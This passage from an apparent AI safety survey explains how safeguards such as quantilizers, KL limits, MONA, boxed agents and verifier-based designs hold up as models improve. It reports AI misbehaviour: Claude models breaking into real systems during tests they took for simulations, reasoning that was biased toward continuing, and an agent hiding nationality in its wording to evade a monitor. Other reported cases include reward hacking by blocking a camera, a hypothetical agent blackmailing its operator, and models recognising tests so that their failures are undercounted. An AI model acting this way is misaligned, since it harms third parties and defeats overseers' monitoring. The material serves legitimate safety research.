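The agent adds these utilities up with weights $\alpha_1 > \dots > \alpha_5$, far enough apart that no gain on lower-weighted utilities can outweigh a failure on a higher-weighted one. Suppose the weights are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, and the task utility lies between −1 and 1. Acting without approval changes the first utility from +1 to −1, a loss of 20. The agent could gain at most $12 + 5 + 2 = 19$ on truthfulness, impact and the task, and nothing on the second utility, because waiting already leaves the switch as it was. The agent therefore waits.

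Learning doesn't remove this preference, because it doesn't come from uncertainty about what people want. Nayebi proved that in a single round the agent waits regardless of what it and the human each know, even when an AI that shared the human's payoff would do better by acting alone.

The guarantee becomes stronger as errors shrink. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ be the largest error in the agent's learned total utility and $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ the amount by which its planning falls short of the best. The probability that it acts without waiting, lies or has a penalised impact is at most

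$$C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}),$$

where $C$ depends on the gaps between the weights. If the smallest impact penalty that the agent must take seriously is 0.5, the weights above give $C = 3.2$. With both errors at 0.01, the bound is 16%, and with both at 0.001 it is 1.6%. But $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the worst error in any situation, so an agent whose predictions improve only on average may not get a better guarantee.

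A finer world model can also make the existing weights too small. Let $c$ be the size of the smallest impact penalty. The fourth weight has to exceed $2/c$ times the fifth, or 4 in this example. If the model can foresee changes as small as 0.001, the fourth weight has to exceed 2,000, and the first three have to rise with it. Nayebi suggests either rounding impacts up to fixed steps or ignoring those below a threshold. The threshold seems less likely to reduce the agent's usefulness, because rounding up would penalize every action with any foreseeable effect by at least a full step.

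Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to agents that create copies of themselves with the same utilities, but only under very restrictive conditions. Every safety margin has to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $B_{\max}$ is the largest possible total utility in a round. The margin for impact is always less than $\alpha_4$, and $B_{\max}$ is more than $4.5\,\alpha_4$, so this condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is below 0.1. The theorem therefore covers only agents that value a reward one step away at less than a tenth of an immediate one. Most agents that make long plans have a much higher $\gamma$.

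People also have to judge the agent's proposals well. Nayebi's proof that the agent benefits people assumes that they stop it whenever an action looks worse than shutdown. An agent that predicts its overseer accurately could choose the true statements most likely to win approval. Nayebi expects the fourth utility to block misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. That would still allow misleading statements that lead to reversible ones. The paper reports no experiments. It proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent that has been tampered with will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

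### When a wrong belief removes caution

In the laser example, acting as if something false were true keeps the AIs safe. By contrast, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during several security tests whose instructions described a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. When Anthropic first reported three of these incidents in July 2026, it attributed them largely to the models' belief that their targets were part of the exercise.

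Anthropic revised this explanation in September 2026, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which also covers a fourth incident. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards the conclusion that let them continue. When researchers showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. In reruns of the incident, clearer evidence led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often, but the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

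An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that the systems were real, but in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Clues that nobody had authorised this made it much less likely to proceed.

A more accurate world model would have helped in some of these cases, but not reliably. Anthropic suggests that models may be inclined to believe they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. Even when that belief is well-founded, it doesn't justify recklessness. Suppose 99.9% of the situations a model meets are simulated, and it then sees evidence that is 100 times as likely in a real situation as in a simulated one. The chance that its situation is real is now about 9%. If finishing the task is worth 1 and the harm in a real situation would be 100,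 the expected harm is about 9. That is more than the task is worth, so the model should stop.

A model that also avoided harmful actions in simulations wouldn't need to judge correctly how likely it is to be in one. Anthropic has found that models show less biased reasoning when their training includes environments that teach appropriate boundaries, such as tasks with a legitimate obstacle where the model is rewarded only for accepting failure.

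The mistaken belief also affected one of the monitors Anthropic later tested on the incidents. It flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

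## Mechanisms that hold steady or strengthen as the model improves

A better world model can't undo a safeguard that never uses the agent's predictions. Some of these safeguards limit how far an agent may depart from a trusted way of behaving, and another limits the time horizon of its training rewards. Other designs rely on a world model and become safer as it grows more accurate.

### Picking at random from the best few per cent

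Suppose an AI manages a company's savings, and we know how likely a competent human manager would be to take each possible action today. Those probabilities are the *base policy*. An ordinary optimiser would take whichever action its world model rates highest, however strange. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a *quantilizer*. It ranks the actions by predicted value, keeps the top actions that together make up a fraction $q$ of the base policy's probability, and picks one at random in proportion to the human's probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and an optimiser.

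The proof that this limits harm is short. Let $D(a)$ be the probability that the base policy takes action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer does. The actions it keeps have a total probability of $q$ under the base policy, so it multiplies each of their probabilities by $1/q$ and sets the rest to zero. No action can therefore have a probability above $D(a)/q$. If $c(a) \ge 0$ is the harm an action does, then

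$$\mathbb E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb E_D[c]}{q}.$$

The agent's predictions determine only which actions are in the top fraction. If the human manager would crash the market on one day in a million, a quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ will do so on at most one day in ten thousand.

Better prediction can still raise the harm towards that limit. If the model's ranking of actions is unrelated to market crashes, the chance of a crash stays at one in a million. If the model correctly predicts that crashing the market is profitable, it ranks every such action in the top 1%, and the chance rises to one in ten thousand. An ordinary optimiser with the same model might crash the market every time.

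The price is usefulness. If the value of the manager's actions follows a normal distribution and the model ranks them perfectly, the tradeoff looks like this:

| $q$ | Average improvement on the human, in standard deviations | Limit on a one-in-a-million harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | 1 in 100 |

Each tenfold increase in the permitted harm brings a smaller improvement than the last. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better.

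*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what the bound assumes about effects that designers leave out of the goal. The guarantee holds if these effects can only make an outcome worse. For example, if they cost the human an average of 0.01 points a day, a quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ loses at most 1 point a day on average. The guarantee fails if the goal can also leave out benefits of any size. Suppose 1% of the human's actions bring an unlisted gain of 99 and the other 99% an unlisted loss of 1. The average is zero, so the human looks harmless, but a quantilizer might choose only among the actions that lose 1. Multiplying both numbers by a million leaves the average at zero but makes the quantilizer's possible loss a million times larger, so only plain imitation of the human still has a guarantee.

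Carey also tested quantilizers in three games with deliberately poor goals. A car that was supposed to reach a finish line earned points for being far to the right, a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a pinball player for its score, which it could raise forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The optimisers exploited all three goals and did worse than the quantilizers. One quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball. Carey notes that the quantilizers had only samples of human play to learn from and copied the best of it imperfectly.

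### What repetition does to the bound

The risk from a quantilizer accumulates when it runs every day. If the chance of a crash is limited to one in ten thousand per day, the chance of at least one crash over 1,000 days can still reach almost 10%. This is tolerable because the human's own risk grows at the same rate, but the problem is much worse for harms that take several steps.

Suppose emptying the company's account takes three steps, and the manager would take each with 1% probability, so the chance of all three is one in a million. A quantilizer that picks complete three-step plans with $q = 1\%$ empties the account at most once in ten thousand tries. If it instead picks each step separately with $q = 1\%$, it may take all three with certainty. MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

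Designers can apply $q$ to complete plans, but then the agent's improvement on the human is spread over all the steps. With ten independent steps of equal importance, the top 1% of plans beat the human by about 0.84 standard deviations per step, compared with 2.67 for a single decision. The forum entry *Quantilization* calls quantilizers more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

A better model can also make a quantilizer useless. In practice the base policy would come from a system that predicts people. If that system predicts the manager well enough to give one trade a probability of 99.9%, all other actions together have a probability of 0.1%, so that trade makes up at least nine tenths of the top 1%. The quantilizer then does almost exactly what the manager would have done. This failure is harmless, and designers could restore some variety by predicting what the manager would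 do in slightly different circumstances, such as with the options listed in another order. A poor predictor is more dangerous. If it puts the chance of a market crash at one in a thousand when the true figure is one in a million, a quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ can crash the market one day in ten.

### Penalties for departing from an imitator

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning have commonly used a softer limit. They start from a base model that has learned to imitate human text, then subtract a penalty for departing from it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average evidence per sample that the text came from the new policy $\pi$ rather than the base policy $\pi_0$. The policy that maximises reward $R$ minus $\beta$ times this divergence is

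$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 1, every other answer has a reward of 0, and the base model gives the harmful one a chance of one in a million. With $\beta = 0.1$ its chance rises to about 2%, and with $\beta = 0.05$ to 99.8%.

A KL limit is much looser than a quantilizer with the same divergence. A quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ has a KL divergence of at most $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, from its base policy (nats are the units when KL divergence is computed with natural logarithms). An agent constrained only by a KL limit of 4.6 nats can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to about 38%, because the KL limit applies to an average over actions, while the quantilizer's limit applies to each action separately.

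Limiting an agent's total variation distance from the base policy can be even less safe than limiting its KL divergence. Total variation distance is roughly the amount of probability that the agent moves from some actions to others. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved that an agent under such a limit moves probability only to actions that are optimal for its goal. An agent allowed to move 1% can therefore give a catastrophic action a 1% chance, even if the trusted humans would never take it. A finite KL limit at least rules out any action that has no chance under the base policy.

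The paper is mainly about what happens when the base policy is a learned imitation of humans. Suppose the humans never wire money to a stranger, but the imitator was trained on too little of their behavior to rule this out and assigns it a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the humans.

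More data mostly doesn't fix this, as Cohen and colleagues proved for an ideal Bayesian imitator. For each hypothesis about how the humans behave, the imitator also considers a twin that behaves identically until some event $E$ happens for the first time, then follows a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward. It resembles the gloomy twin in Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, except that it loosens the constraint on the agent instead of making it more cautious. The twin's program is longer by $\Delta$ bits, enough to describe the event, the reward and a few technical details. Each bit halves its initial probability, so it starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability of the original, and no amount of data can separate the two until $E$ happens. If $\Delta$ is 20 (an invented figure), an agent that waits for $E$ can then follow the reward-maximising plan for the rest of its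 life with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats.

As the imitator sees more data, fewer simple events remain that have never happened, so $\Delta$ grows. But Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare the simplest new event in your life last month with the simplest in your second month of life, and point out that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

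Their experiment used the language model Mixtral as both base policy and environment. An agent played a teacher talking to a student, and earned reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. It had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for an entire conversation of 256 tokens (words or fragments of words). The agent learned to say nothing, because mutual silence reliably earned reward: an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The first few silences used much of the budget, but the base model then predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of what remained. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies.

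A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to an event with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to an apologetic student, so the agent had probably gone further from human behaviour than its budget suggested. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. Lengthening the conversation without raising the budget didn't make silence rarer, and with 20 nats silence became more common. Developers should therefore watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

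This is evidence for part of the theory, because the agent found a simple, inhuman behaviour that the imitator hadn't ruled out. But the theorem concerns plans that are simple because they maximise reward. Silence is simple regardless of how much reward it earns, and the systems were too weak to demonstrate the kind of plan the theorem describes.

The proposed fix is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about what a human would do and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses put the chance of wiring money to a stranger at 2%, 0.1% and zero, the imitator uses zero, and any finite limit on KL divergence from the imitator rules that action out. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a human for help. As the agent learns, the hypotheses converge and it asks for help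 less often, so it becomes more useful without becoming less safe. A quantilizer built on this imitator would also recover its original bound, since $Q(a)$ could not exceed $1/q$ times the human's true probability of taking $a$.

The result depends on the correct hypothesis being in the set the imitator keeps. Suppose the correct hypothesis starts with a probability of one in a thousand. To be 99% confident of never dropping it, the imitator has to keep every hypothesis with at least about a hundred-thousandth of the total probability. If the correct hypothesis was never in the set, the proof doesn't rule out the imitator doing things the humans never would. Nobody knows how to build a practical version. An ensemble of models might be a start, though Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one where a catastrophe is possible.

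### Rewards that look one step ahead

Reinforcement learning normally trains an agent to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards, so an agent can learn to do something now that makes later rewards easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that reason. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent at step $i$ learns to maximise only

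$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can take as long as necessary, and even run a research project to decide, but mustn't wait to see how the action turns out.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that training gives such an agent no incentive to control any later state or reward. An agent with an excellent world model may know how to tamper with next week's evaluation, but doing so adds nothing to its reward today unless the overseer approves of the tampering.

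They tested this in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator rewarded tests for being correct but not for covering the whole problem. Ordinary training produced tests so simple that almost any code would pass, and the code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but wrote better code.

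In the loan experiment, a model summarised each application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it based on the summary. The researchers built the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. The ordinary agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, while its penalties from a monitor stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone. For example, it wrote favourably of a Welsh applicant's "very low debt-to-income ratio" but expressed concern about how little disposable income an English applicant with identical finances had left. The MONA agent reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

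The last setting was a gridworld in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in, but the agent could deliver two boxes by using one to block the camera. For example, suppose delivering one box takes 10 steps and blocking the camera to deliver both takes 25. The agent would earn 0.90 for the first and 1.75 for the second, so an ordinary agent blocks the camera. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to look. A one-step agent pushed a single box as intended, and cheating appeared as the horizon grew. When they added noise to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but it still did so without cheating over a range of horizons.

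MONA depends on the overseer approving actions based on a forecast of their results, not the results themselves. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement in the loan experiment with the results that a frozen copy of the decision-maker achieved, the agent went back to hiding the applicant's nationality in the tone of its writing. If approval depends on actual outcomes, it rewards any method that produces those outcomes, including cheating that nobody understands.

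MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The programming agent could still write code that recognises the expected tests and prints their answers, and any MONA agent has an incentive to make its overseer think an action will turn out well. A better world model makes this problem worse, because an agent that predicts its overseer more accurately can find more persuasive actions. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate. They don't recommend MONA for present systems, since it would probably rule out moves like AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to expert Go players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA also only removes an incentive, so if another part of training gives a model a preference for long-term schemes, the method won't remove that preference.

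### An agent in a sealed room

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes an agent that should become safer as it learns. The agent, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types back replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn zero reward. BoMAI maximizes only the reward within the current episode.

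BoMAI can use the outside world only by influencing the operator, who can act on that influence only after leaving the room, when the episode's rewards are already final. Taking over a bank or a government could not increase those rewards, so an agent with an accurate world model has no reason to try.

But the agent has to learn this, and accurate predictions alone aren't enough. In one possible world model, the reward is whatever the operator types. In another, it is the number in the computer's memory, which somebody outside could change later. Both models predict the same observations as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. An agent that believed the second model might try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that eventually rewrites the memory.

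Cohen and colleagues handle this with the agent's prior, which penalises a world model for the memory it needs during an episode. Each unit of memory multiplies the model's initial probability by a number $\beta$ below 1. A harmless model can leave the outside world frozen until the door opens and compute what happened there between episodes, when memory use carries no penalty. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to compute those events as they happen. If that takes 30 more units of memory, a $\beta$ of 0.9 makes the dangerous model 24 times less likely, and a $\beta$ of 0.5 makes it about a billion times less likely. They proved that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1.

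This assumes that every sufficiently accurate dangerous model needs more memory than the correct one. The evidence is thin, as Cohen and colleagues admit. They looked up the smallest successful neural networks for ten simple control tasks and found that tasks with more variables tended to need wider networks, with some exceptions. A pendulum with three variables needed 8 units, while a car with two needed 20, and two walking tasks with the same 24 variables needed 400 and 1,600. If the assumption is false, the penalty may favour a dangerous model, and further training won't correct the mistake, because the two models make the same predictions about everything the agent has seen.

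The room must also be sealed. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass box inside two layers of vacuum and two of concrete, with a Faraday cage and pressure sensors that trigger a mechanism to destroy the whole apparatus. If information leaks out anyway, an accurate model becomes a safety risk, because the outside world can then affect the agent's reward and the agent will learn this.

BoMAI's risk is greatest early on. At first it knows too little to carry out a plan involving the outside world, and eventually it learns that it has no reason to, because opening the door ends the reward. In between, it might understand the outside world fairly well without having learned this about the reward. Cohen and colleagues offer only informal reasons to think this won't happen. The agent never observes the outside world directly, while a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some early episodes, can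 repeatedly show it that opening the door ends the reward. I find this plausible for an agent that starts with no knowledge, but less convincing for one that begins as a language model, which would already know a great deal about the outside world before its first episode.

BoMAI might also try to blackmail the operator by threatening damage outside. Cohen and colleagues reply that such a threat would be hard to make credible, since the agent could carry it out only through the operator, who can go home and do nothing. A more ordinary problem is that BoMAI might give answers that are convincing but not correct. They think people could fix this by trial and error, because an unambitious agent's mistakes would not be catastrophic. BoMAI would need far too much computation to run in practice.

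### A predictor that proposes nothing

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose building a *Scientist AI* instead of an agent. It has no goals in the world and only explains and predicts. One part generates theories that account for the data, and another answers questions by weighing those theories. The Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for a separate agent. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause a specified harm, and the system blocks the action if that probability is too high.

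In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argued for a cautious estimate of the chance of harm: the highest chance given by any theory that is still plausible, rather than an average over theories weighted by their probabilities. They choose the plausible theories using a theorem that Cohen and colleagues also use for their pessimistic imitator. They rank the theories by probability and keep each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. If the correct theory started with probability $w$ and $\alpha < \delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ it stays in the set forever. Whenever it is in the set, the true chance of harm can't exceed the estimate.

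Suppose an agent wants to change the settings of a chemical plant, and there are three theories about what will happen. If the correct one started with a probability of at least 10%, then $\alpha = 0.4\%$ keeps it in the set with at least 95% probability. With invented figures:

| | Theory A | Theory B | Theory C | Average estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an explosion | 0.1% | 5% | 80% | | |
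| Theory's probability at first | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.3% | 80% |
| Later | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Later still | 99.9% | 0.08% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A guardrail that blocks anything above 1% would allow the change at the second stage if it used the average. If theory B is correct, that change has a 5% chance of causing an explosion. The cautious guardrail blocks the change until the third stage. Better prediction strengthens this mechanism, because more data makes it less obstructive while the limit on harm stays valid throughout.

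The bound again assumes that the correct theory, or one that agrees with it about the harm, is on the list. If every theory omits a certain chemical reaction, the guardrail can assign zero probability to the explosion it would cause and approve the plan. Someone also has to define the harm in terms the theories use, which brings back the difficulties with learned concepts. A real system would only approximate these probabilities with a neural network. An agent that proposes thousands of plans and keeps the ones that pass will tend to find those whose danger the network underestimates, much as an optimiser finds the answers that a reward model overrates.

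Leaving out goals may also be harder than it sounds. A person can ask a pure predictor which action would best achieve some goal, and then that person or a simple program can carry out the answer, so that together they act as an agent. In June 2025 Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop predictors without goals.

### Checking the agent against a separate model

A Scientist AI still has to learn its theories. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of designs in which people can inspect the model used to judge what is safe. In these designs, a world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or at least a quantified guarantee, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

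For the AI that runs a building's ventilation, the model might describe how air moves between rooms, and the specification might forbid carbon dioxide above a certain level. The AI can use whatever it has learned to write a new control program, but the program runs only if the verifier proves that it meets the specification. Replacing the AI with a much better one doesn't change the model or the required proof. The better AI will find more efficient programs that pass.

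So the guarantee is exactly as good as the separate model. Let $p$ be the chance of harm that the verifier has established, and let $\varepsilon$ be the most by which the model can misjudge the probability of any event under the chosen program. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) \le p + \varepsilon.$$

With a proof that $p$ is below one in a million and a model that can be wrong by 1%, the real limit is about 1%. Making the proven bound a thousand times tighter would make almost no difference, while halving the model's error would halve the limit.

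A more capable agent can make $\varepsilon$ harder to keep small, even though it can't change the proof. If the checking model leaves out carbon monoxide, a program that saves energy by drawing in air from beside the boiler may pass. A weak agent would be unlikely to find that program. A strong one searches more programs and may well know about the boiler, but unless it has some reason to mention carbon monoxide, its knowledge improves only the search, not the check. The checking model therefore needs to be accurate about the programs the agent is likely to find, not just the ones engineers have tried. It helps to make this model deliberately vague where people are ignorant, so that the verifier must prove safety for every possibility they haven't excluded.

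Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the idea with a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI. AI systems have since become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, so the verifier looks less like the bottleneck than it did in 2024. But the approach still needs a model of the hospital or power grid, and proving that a system meets its specification doesn't make it safer if the specification forbids the wrong things. The approach seems practical for narrow systems such as the ventilation program, where engineers already know most of what can go wrong. Applying it to an assistant that talks to people all day would first require a mathematical description of how its words affect them.

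## Measuring a mechanism across model generations

Few of the experiments described so far varied the quality of the agent's world model. Turner and colleagues compared a perfect model with no model, and Hudson didn't vary the model's quality. The six-step procedure can suggest how a mechanism will behave with a better model, but somebody still has to test this by running the same mechanism on a series of models.

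### Keep the mechanism fixed and vary the model

Experimenters should keep the mechanism's formula, weights and thresholds the same. A probe is a partial exception, since engineers have to convert or refit it for each new network. The experimenters then change one thing about the agent at a time, such as its size, training length or sensor quality. They should also measure how accurate the mechanism's inputs are, because a larger model doesn't necessarily predict side effects better.

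Harm and usefulness need separate plots, each with and without the mechanism. Suppose an assistant tidies people's files, and a rule makes it ask before any deletion that it predicts the owner would regret. These invented results are for 1,000 tasks:

| Model | Tasks completed without the rule | Tasks completed with it | Harmful deletions without the rule | Harmful deletions with it | Share of harm prevented |
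|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 400 | 380 | 20 | 4 | 80% |
| Medium | 600 | 570 | 20 | 6 | 70% |
| Large | 800 | 790 | 5 | 4 | 20% |

The rule has nearly stopped working with the large model, which is safe mostly because it attempts fewer harmful deletions. If the next model attempts more, the rule may stop only a fifth of them. A team that tested only the assistant with the rule would miss this, because the amount of harm is about the same for every model. A combined score would hide the problem even more. With one point per completed task and a loss of ten per harmful deletion, the score for the assistant with the rule rises from 340 to 510 to 750 as the rule weakens.

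The experiment also has to be large. The team needs about 20,000 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 4 harmful deletions per 1,000 tasks from 6 at the usual 5% significance level, and it needs many more for rarer harms.

### Abrupt shifts

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give a good reason not to rely on a trend across several models to predict the result for the next one. They studied flawed goals rather than safety mechanisms, but a test of a mechanism needs the same design. They trained agents to control traffic, set social-distancing rules in an epidemic, give insulin to a diabetic patient and play the Atari game Riverraid. For these four settings they wrote nine *proxy rewards*, each an imperfect stand-in for what the designers wanted, and measured the true reward separately. They varied the number of parameters in the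 agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting.

Larger agents earned less true reward with five of the nine proxies. In four of those five, the fall was abrupt and the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

One of these agents controlled cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption, while larger ones stopped the joining cars on the ramp. If 40 cars are travelling at 25 metres per second and letting one more merge would slow all 41 to 24, keeping that car on the ramp gives a higher average of 24.4, counting the stopped car, but its passengers never arrive. There isn't much middle ground between merging and not merging, which helps explain why the true reward fell suddenly as the networks grew, with little warning in the results from the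 small ones.

The insulin agents got worse gradually. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the true reward was the patient's total bill. An emergency visit cost $1,350 and a unit of insulin cost $0.32, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' treatment still cost more overall.

Network size doesn't directly measure the accuracy of a world model, so Pan and colleagues also tried other measures of capability. The closest to world-model accuracy was the rate of random testing in the epidemic simulation, because more testing gave the agent a clearer view of infections. It left the proxy reward about the same but slightly lowered the true reward, because the proxy omitted the political cost of the agent's rules. Greater capability is harmless, though, when the proxy and the true goal continue to agree,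 as in Riverraid, where larger agents trained to survive while shooting as little as possible also scored more points.

Checking that the two rewards agree today isn't enough. In most of the cases, they had a strong positive correlation even though the agents exploited the difference between them.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could detect the bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They scored each detector by its *AUROC*, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen bad agent a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would score 50%. Each of the three detectors they reported in most detail scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks. On the epidemic task, one scored 88% and another 45%. Distance from a trusted policy did not reliably detect bad agents in these tests, though it can still be useful as a limit on what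 an agent does.

### Smooth curves for reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found a much more regular pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When developers optimise a language model against a reward model, its answers improve at first, but past some point they get worse while the reward model's score keeps rising, which is called *overoptimisation*.

Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these comparisons. The researchers then optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one. They did this by reinforcement learning, or by generating $n$ answers and choosing the one with the highest score. Let $d$ be the square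 root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original language models. When choosing the best of $n$ answers, the true score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the answers improve at first, and $\beta$ how soon the improvement reverses. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ for both reward models and $\beta = 0.25$ or $0.15$, the true scores are:

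| Answers to choose from | Small reward model ($\beta = 0.25$) | Large reward model ($\beta = 0.15$) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.92 | 1.12 |
| 150 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.54 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 | 1.66 |

A developer who stopped at 150 answers would see both systems improving, and would miss that the one with the small reward model peaks and then gets worse under a stronger search.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000, which shows that some safety-relevant trends can be predicted in advance. A better reward model delays overoptimisation, so this mechanism strengthens as the overseer's model improves. A larger language model didn't make overoptimisation start earlier, since models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true scores at nearly the same divergence. But two sizes are too few to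 rule out a threshold, and Pan's abrupt shifts appeared only across a wide range.

They also tried penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning. The penalty did not improve the true score at a given divergence, so its effect resembled stopping the training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. They also advise caution about extrapolating the curves, because their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately and the pattern may not hold once models can.

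A similar curve appears in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula Gao's team had found for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic formula. Gao and colleagues also found that more preference data helped, but they found no clean law for how much it helped, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal.

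### When the model recognises the test

A better world model can weaken a test as well as the mechanism it measures, because a model that understands its situation may be able to tell the test from real use. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*.

It isn't misbehaviour in itself, and a model that acts the same either way does no harm by noticing. The trouble is in interpreting a good result. Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of its tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in a share $m$ of the situations it takes to be real. The tests will show misbehaviour at a rate of

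$$(1-r)\,m.$$

If $m$ is 5% and $r$ is 80%, the measured failure rate is 1%. If the next model recognises 95% of tests but is otherwise no better, the measured rate falls to 0.25%, and the developer reports a fourfold improvement. Recognition also weakens the evidence from a perfect score. If a model passes all 300 tests but recognised 240 of them, only 60 are informative, and the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate rises from 1% to about 5%.

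Researchers disagree about how a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested changes with size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) compared 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and reported that this awareness grows with size along a predictable curve. It left out the Qwen family because those models showed unusual patterns. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested that claim on 11 models from three families, including Qwen 2.5, and found no such curve. Probes could detect signs of evaluation awareness in the models' internal activity, but in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 the best probe's AUROC either rose and then fell as the models got larger, or declined.

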